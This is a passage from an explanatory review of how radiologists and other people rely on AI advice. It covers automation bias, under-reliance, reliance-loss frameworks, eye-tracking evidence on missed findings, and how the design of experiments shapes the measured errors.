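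The analysis also assumes that radiologists would read the uncertain films as they did in the experiment, where these were mixed with easier ones. But if radiologists received only the films the AI was uncertain about, they would know that before looking and might read them differently.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this problem with members of the public who checked whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers first showed these probabilities to 1,501 people and measured how accurate the participants were at each probability level. They used the results to predict how well different policies would work, then tested five policies on another 2,000 people.

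| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **People without AI** | 68.9% |
| **People with the AI's probability** | 72.3% |
| **People with one of three probability levels** | 72.5% |
| **AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without AI** | 74.7% |
| **AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with AI** | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People did worse than the AI when its confidence was fairly high, because they gave its probability too little weight, but better when its confidence was low. Letting the AI decide the clear cases therefore helped. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added almost nothing, similar to the result for chest X-rays.

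The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI accepted every statement it rated more than 58% likely to be true and passed the rest to people without showing a probability. If people answered as before, they would get 61.2% of the remaining statements right. If they allowed for fewer of these statements being true, they would get 65.3%. The researchers didn't test this version, but the similar policy in the fourth row of the table scored 74.7%, almost exactly the 74.8% they had predicted.

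Participants in that experiment knew what share of the remaining statements were true. Radiologists would need similar information about the films they receive. They might still overreact to it, as Al-Bazzaz's readers may have done with a test set that contained many cancers.

Radiologists may also reorganise their work in unplanned ways. The German screening software showed whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal before a radiologist opened it. Eisemann and colleagues found that some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because cases were easier to discuss at consensus meetings if everyone had used the same viewer. These radiologists read the less straightforward cases without AI support, much as they would under the chest X-ray policy, but largely for convenience.

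In the fact-checking experiment, replacing the AI's exact probability with one of three levels also made no significant difference to accuracy, so a display can be simple without losing much accuracy. Exaggerating the AI's confidence to make up for people's underuse of it looks less promising. If the screen showed 100% whenever the AI's probability was at least 75%, and made similar changes at the low end, accuracy would be an estimated 74.7% as long as nobody noticed. Once people learned to allow for the exaggeration, it would fall to an estimated 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected with unaltered probabilities.

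A better AI would leave less for people to do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That may not hold in radiology, where the doctor often has the patient's clinical history and the AI does not.

### Training and warnings

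There is no convincing controlled evidence that training radiologists, warning them about automation bias, or telling them the AI's error rates reduces either kind of error. To test training, researchers would need to train some radiologists and not others, then measure how often each group followed correct and wrong AI reads.

Several experiments included instruction but gave it to every participant. In the double-reading experiment, all four second readers got a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and practised on ten cases. Agarwal and colleagues told all their radiologists how accurate the AI was and showed them examples. Neither experiment can show whether the instruction helped, though in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment it wasn't enough to make the AI useful on average.

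Jabbour's results are also discouraging. Before clinicians could use the version that hid scores, they had to confirm that a hidden score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They still undertreated patients whose scores were hidden. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points among those who hadn't. The first group may have learned from experience what a missing score meant, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

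The fact-checkers still gave the AI too little weight even with feedback, which showed them the correct answer after every statement. They might have done even worse without it, but the experiment had no group without feedback for comparison.

Their mistakes suggest what training might need to cover. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that participants responded about as strongly as they should to the AI's probability, but far too strongly to their own evidence. Telling such people that the AI is accurate would not address the main problem, which is that they overrate their own judgment. Radiologists may differ, and nobody has compared teaching them about the AI's accuracy with teaching them about their own overconfidence.

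*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended training and other remedies without assessing whether they worked. Until someone runs a trial of warning radiologists about automation bias, it is unclear whether the warning would do more good than harm. Like having radiologists answer before they see the AI's read, it might make them follow fewer of the AI's wrong reads but also fewer of its right ones.

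## Is this one failure of calibration or two?

Readers who trust the AI exactly as much as they should will still miss some cancers that they had found without it, so these misses alone don't show that readers trust the AI too much.

Suppose a radiologist answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90% correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 films, both are right on 720, only the AI on 180, only the radiologist on 80, and neither on 20. They disagree on 260 films, and the AI is right on 180 of those, or 69%. If the radiologist has no other information about who is right, the best policy is to side with the AI every time, which gives 900 right answers instead of 800. But on the 100 films where the AI is wrong, this policy gives no right answers, while the radiologist alone would have got 80. An experiment that used only those films would show accuracy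 falling from 80% to zero, even though the radiologist was following the best policy available.

Too little trust can produce a similar fall. The table shows a radiologist who sides with the AI in a random half of disagreements, first with this AI and then with a worse one.

| | AI right on 90% of films | AI right on 70% of films |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy where the AI is wrong, working alone** | 80% | 80% |
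| **Accuracy where the AI is wrong, with the AI** | 40% | 40% |
| **Overall accuracy, working alone** | 80% | 80% |
| **Overall accuracy, with the AI** | 85% | 75% |
| **Best policy** | Always side with the AI (90%) | Never side with the AI (80%) |

Wrong AI reads do the same harm in both columns, even though this radiologist trusts the better AI too little and the worse one too much. So the drop from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues measured on cancers the AI had missed doesn't by itself show that their readers trusted the AI too much.

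Researchers often judge reliance by how each case turned out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how reliance is measured, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. By that definition, the radiologist who always sides with the 90%-accurate AI over-relies on it, even though no other policy would do better.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer to judge whether following the AI was a sensible strategy, given how well the person and the AI could be expected to do. In one of their examples, two people can tell perfectly when an AI is right and follow it only then. One would score 82% and the other 55%, because they still have to find the right answer themselves when the AI is wrong.

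The 80/90 example is limited, however, because radiologists usually know more than a bare yes or no, and some findings are too obvious to give up. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, radiologists almost never missed four particular cancers when reading alone, but missed 21% to 33% of them when the film was labelled normal. Suppose one of these radiologists was 97% sure of a tumour, or odds of about 32 to 1. "Normal" appeared on 4 of the 45 cancer films and 37 of the 45 healthy ones, so it should divide the odds by about nine. If the label and the radiologist's read were independent, the chance of cancer would still be nearly 80%, more than enough to justify a CT, so the radiologist shouldn't have changed their mind.

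### Three explanations

Radiologists follow wrong AI reads and give too little weight to correct ones. This has at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **One wrong level of trust** | A group of readers errs mainly in one direction, and raising or lowering its trust removes most of the loss. |
| **Poor discrimination** | The same readers follow wrong reads and reject right ones, and changing their trust reduces one error but increases the other. |
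| **Separate failures** | The errors come apart, so that some remedies, kinds of case or groups of readers show one without the other. |

Poor discrimination between correct and incorrect AI reads explains more of the evidence than a wrong level of trust does. But it probably isn't the full explanation in mammography, where the AI may also change what readers look at.

### Can one wrong weight explain the errors?

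The chest X-ray experiment is the best test of the first explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues recorded radiologists' probability estimates with and without the AI. When the AI was uncertain, the estimates moved in the wrong direction on average. Giving the AI's read the wrong weight would change only how far the estimates moved, so the researchers' model needed a second error, in which radiologists treat the AI's read as independent of their own.

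Radiologists' two errors may come from one mistaken belief about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists break the rules of probability or follow them with a false picture of the AI. For example, a radiologist might think of the AI as a mediocre colleague looking at a different film of the same patient. This radiologist would discount the AI's opinion because the colleague is mediocre, and count it as fresh evidence because the film is different. Both steps would follow from the same belief, but the radiologist's answers would look like those of someone making two errors.

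If so, teaching radiologists how the AI works might correct both. It might also correct only one, because the belief that the AI is mediocre is separate from the belief that it read a different film. The participants had already read about the AI's accuracy and been told in the instructions that it used only the chest X-ray, but they could have known both facts without knowing how to use them.

The formula may also be wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested it on 377 Americans, who estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. After each estimate, they saw an AI's label ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could change their answer.

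Participants shifted their estimates most when the label contradicted a confident first answer, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the label agreed with a confident answer. The log-odds formula instead predicts the largest shifts when people are unsure. Evidence that takes someone from 10% to 20% should take someone who starts at 50% to 69%.

A simpler rule fitted the group's answers better. Each person moves part of the way from their own estimate to the nearest probability that agrees with the label. Suppose "Over 21" means at least 50%, and someone moves 30% of the way. They would go from 10% to 22% and from 40% to 43%, and stay at 70%. This one number is enough to produce both effects, since a wrong label moves people most when they were confidently right, and a correct label leaves those who disagreed with it on the wrong side of 50%.

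There are reasons to doubt that this answer carries over to radiologists, who saw percentages in the chest X-ray experiment. Kovach and colleagues also note that, in an early version of that study, the log-odds formula with signal dependence neglect beat 11 other models. The simple rule also describes the average better than individuals. Only 47% of the age-guessers passed a test for a point beyond which an agreeing label no longer moved them.

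About half of the participants learned how the AI was trained and how often it was right for people over and under 21, but their answers still showed the same three tendencies.

### How often to follow the AI, and when

A reader can follow an AI the right number of times but on the wrong films. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. They begin by noting that people with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers grade the same decisions case by case, most of the loss seems to come from accepting wrong advice. Rezazade Mehrizi's mammogram readers showed the same pattern.

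The framework covers choices between two answers, the person's own and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Cases where the two agree don't count, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of the 260 disagreements among the 1,000 films in the 80/90 example involve an old scar, which the radiologist can see. On those 60 films, the AI is right 20 times and the radiologist 40 times. On the other 200 films, the AI is right 160 times and the radiologist 40 times.

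The baseline is the best score possible without looking at individual films. Here it is 900, which comes from always siding with the AI. The benchmark is the best score possible for an ideal reader, who uses everything they can see on each film. This reader sides with the AI on the 200 films without scars and keeps their own answer on the 60 with scars, scoring 920. The appropriate level of reliance is the ideal reader's, which is 200 out of 260, or 77%.

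Two hypothetical readers fall short of the ideal in different ways. Reader A sides with the AI on half of the films with scars and half of the others. Reader B sides with it on all 60 films with scars and 140 of the others.

| | Ideal reader | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements in which they side with the AI (of 260)** | 200 | 130 | 200 |
| **Right AI answers they accept (of 180)** | 160 | 90 | 132 |
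| **Right answers of their own they keep (of 80)** | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| **Right answers in total (of 1,000)** | 920 | 850 | 864 |
| **Reliance loss** | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| **Discrimination loss** | 0 | 28 | 56 |

To split reader A's loss of 70 films, Guo and colleagues would ask how well someone could do while siding with the AI exactly 130 times. The best choice is 130 films without scars, which gives 878 right answers. The gap between 920 and 878 is reliance loss, the cost of siding with the AI too seldom. The gap between 878 and 850 is discrimination loss, the cost of choosing the wrong films. (The researchers divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 20 films, so that they can compare experiments.)

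Reader B sides with the AI as often as the ideal reader does, so all of B's loss comes from choosing the wrong films. B could still gain from trusting the AI more, since siding with it every time would score 900. The ideal reader's level of reliance is appropriate only for someone who can pick the right films, and anyone who can't may do better with a cruder rule.

More common measures would miss some of this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they hold firm when they were right and the AI is wrong. Reader A and the ideal reader each hold firm in 40 of 80 cases of the second kind and give up a right answer in the other 40, so they look equally good at resisting wrong advice.

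Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments, none of them in radiology. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Nearly all of their lost performance came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions. They also sided with it somewhat too often, which the original researchers had suspected was the problem, but this reduced their performance very little.

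In another study, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss, so hospitals that have radiologists answer first may not fix both errors. In the third, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reader would have gained little from their opinions.

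These estimates probably overstate discrimination loss. Nearly every question or defendant was different, and the main analysis assumed the ideal reader could tell from the details of each case who would turn out to be right, which no real person could know. Guo and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they grouped similar cases, which makes the problem less serious.

The framework also can't explain why someone discriminates badly. They may misjudge when the AI is likely to be right, or when they are likely to be right themselves. Martin found that radiologists with better self-knowledge gain more from AI than equally accurate colleagues. The effect was small, but it suggests that misjudging oneself matters too.

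### Do readers who follow wrong reads also reject right ones?

In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues looked for both problems in ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

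So the same groups both followed wrong advice and underused correct advice. They could tell right advice from wrong only somewhat, and they also switched too seldom. In 100 typical cases, the AI would disagree with the person in about 34, and be right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34. If they had switched every time, they would have been right in about 21.

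Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, broke each tie. This person would side with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The researchers attribute most of the tiebreaker's advantage to people being poor at telling right advice from wrong. But their averages suggest that the tiebreaker did better mainly by siding with the AI far more often. The gap between the two rates is 18 points for the tiebreaker and 14 for people who saw the advice, so the tiebreaker was only slightly more discriminating.

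People can therefore get better results without getting better at judging the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which is also outside radiology, people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. A richer display raised the share of right advice they followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall, they responded correctly to the advice in 66.9% of cases, up from 61.8%. The display made people trust the AI more, which helped because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same two changes would have raised the total by less than one point.

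Radiologists can sometimes tell good advice from bad. In Gaube's chest X-ray experiment, they accepted far more of the correct diagnoses than of the incorrect ones. But they still followed some wrong advice and rejected some correct advice. Trying to reduce one of these errors may increase the other, as seemed to happen when veterinary radiologists gave their own answers before seeing the AI's output.

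Heatmaps may be an exception. In Pesapane's Milan experiment, they cut the share of altered AI reads that misled junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. About one in six altered cases still misled the most experienced group. The junior readers could have got better at telling wrong AI reads from right ones, or they could have become more suspicious of all AI reads. To tell which, we would need to know whether the heatmaps also made them reject more correct reads.

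### Failing to look

The analysis so far assumes that a radiologist forms an opinion and then decides how to use the AI's. But the AI can also affect the radiologist's initial opinion by changing where they look.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine used radiologists' gaze to sort missed lung nodules on chest X-rays into three types of error. A miss was a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed near the nodule, a recognition error if it landed there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

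Better calibrated trust at the moment of decision wouldn't help with a search error, because the radiologist has no evidence to weigh against the AI's. The log-odds model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that radiologists see the same things with or without the AI on the screen.

Suppose a radiologist working alone notices a faint nodule and puts the chance of disease at 40%. With an AI that finds nothing, the same radiologist never looks at that part of the lung and answers 4%. The odds have fallen from 2:3 to 1:24, a factor of 16. If the AI's read should have divided the odds by only 4, someone fitting the model would conclude that the radiologist gave it twice the proper weight. This would count as automation bias in the economists' sense, even though the radiologist gave the AI's read no weight when estimating the chance of disease after looking at the scan.

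Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted the AI on average, so search errors of this kind can't have dominated their results. But if the AI sometimes led radiologists to look less, those cases would have raised the estimated weight, and the true weight at the moment of decision would be even lower than 0.26.

Direct evidence that AI changes how radiologists search is mixed. In Taib's study, readers made slightly fewer fixations on cancers the AI had missed. In Gommers's, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but ranked cancers more accurately. In the chest X-ray pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, however, radiologists shown boxes around suspicious areas found the lesion sooner and spent longer on it, but they also took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

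An AI's marks therefore don't always narrow the search. The effect may depend on whether readers use the marks as a starting point or look only at the marked areas, which could vary with the display, the time available and the kind of image.

### Missing marks and false marks

Readers with one general level of trust should accept an AI's marks about as readily as the absence of a mark, allowing for how reliable each is. Mammogram readers don't seem to do this. Taib's readers missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked, but raised fewer false alarms when it marked healthy women. Screening panels in Stockholm dismissed most women whom only the AI had flagged. The lung-clot records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied show a similar gap, but that gap could have appeared even if the radiologists had ignored the AI.

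In breast screening, both errors lead to fewer recalls. Readers send home women with cancer when a missing AI mark reassures them, and panels do the same when they dismiss a correct mark. A general reluctance to recall could produce both errors, whatever readers thought of the AI. But it can't fully explain the errors in other settings, because the label "Abnormal" made Bernstein's radiologists order more needless CTs, and false marks made inexperienced aneurysm readers recommend more follow-up scans.

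Another possibility is that a mark is easier to check than the absence of one. A mark points to one place, and a reader who sees nothing wrong there will probably dismiss it, which is right for most false alarms but wrong for a faint cancer. When there is no mark, the reader has to search the whole image to check whether the AI missed something. The same reader could therefore reject correct marks and accept the AI's misses without trusting it too much or too little in general.

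If readers can dismiss false marks but can't make up for missing ones, hospitals should set the AI's cut-off so that it marks more. For this reason, according to AuntMinnie, Taib's team advises developers to put avoiding missed cancers first, but without adding marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. But it's hard to see how a given system could miss fewer cancers without marking more places.

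Jabbour's experiment with hospital clinicians is further evidence that one error can change without the other, because hiding misleading scores reduced overtreatment but not undertreatment. If a single level of trust caused both, we would expect hiding the scores to reduce both.

### Different errors in different people

An average can also combine two groups that each make a different error. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more likely to follow wrong advice. If this pattern were general, hospitals would need to encourage senior radiologists to trust the AI more and junior ones to trust it less.

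Older results are less consistent with this. In a study of mammogram CAD by Povyakalo and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy cases. It lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points among the six who were best. The skilled readers may have done worse with the software because they could find cancers that it couldn't.

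Radiologists differ, but the conflict doesn't depend on those differences. In the belief-updating analysis, individual weights clustered around the group average, so those radiologists don't look like a mixture of people who ignore the AI and people who defer to it.

### How much do the experiments' designs explain?

Studies that report harm from wrong AI reads often use invented mistakes, simple labels and test sets full of errors. The main study that reports underuse of AI reads used a real AI, percentages and a more ordinary mix of films. Each of these differences could explain part of the disagreement.

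A real AI tends to fail on hard cases, but mistakes invented for an experiment can fall on any case. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, when the AI was wrong, more than half of the second opinions gave the same wrong answer, even though the people giving them hadn't seen the AI's. Readers would get fewer of these hard cases right on their own, so the AI can mislead them on fewer. Experiments that use invented mistakes on easier films may therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary AI error lowers readers' accuracy. But Taib and colleagues used a real system's mistakes and still found a large fall in accuracy.

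The answer format also affects how an error is classified. A small move towards a wrong AI read can look like neglect when radiologists answer on a slider, but like automation bias in the medical sense when they answer yes or no and the move crosses their threshold for follow-up.

Habits that would work well elsewhere also score badly on test sets full of AI errors. Nobody should have expected the radiologists in Dratsch's study to know that an apparently reliable product had begun to fail. In Taib's set the AI was right on only 32 of 60 mammograms, so always siding with it would be a poor policy there, but might be close to the best one at the AI's usual accuracy.

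Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, who points out that readers miss a larger share of cases when a disease is rarer. He puts the rate of cancer in North American breast screening at about 0.4%. Without AI, readers in a clinic may miss a larger share of cancers than they would in an experiment where cancer is more common, so they have more to gain from correct flags. They also see far more false flags for each correct one, and learn to dismiss them.

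The answer key can also change how often people appear to follow wrong AI reads. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes people who labelled medical images with an AI's help. They accepted a wrong AI read in 15.6% of trials, according to the original answers for 50 images. The rate fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist reference and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. Dropping the ambiguous images accounted for about half of the fall, and the new answers accounted for the rest.

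The new answer key also changed which errors people seemed to make. They accepted both false alarms and misses under the original key, but only misses under the new one. When the researchers counted a borderline grade as healthy, 247 of 354 errors were accepted false alarms, and when they counted it as diseased, all 533 errors were accepted misses. The choice of answer key could also explain some of the difference between missing marks and false marks in other studies, particularly where experts disagree about the right answer. This is less of a concern for cancers confirmed by biopsy.

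These differences in design probably explain much of the variation in the size of the errors, but they can't explain why both errors exist, because the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's study made both with the same supposed AI and the same set of mammograms.
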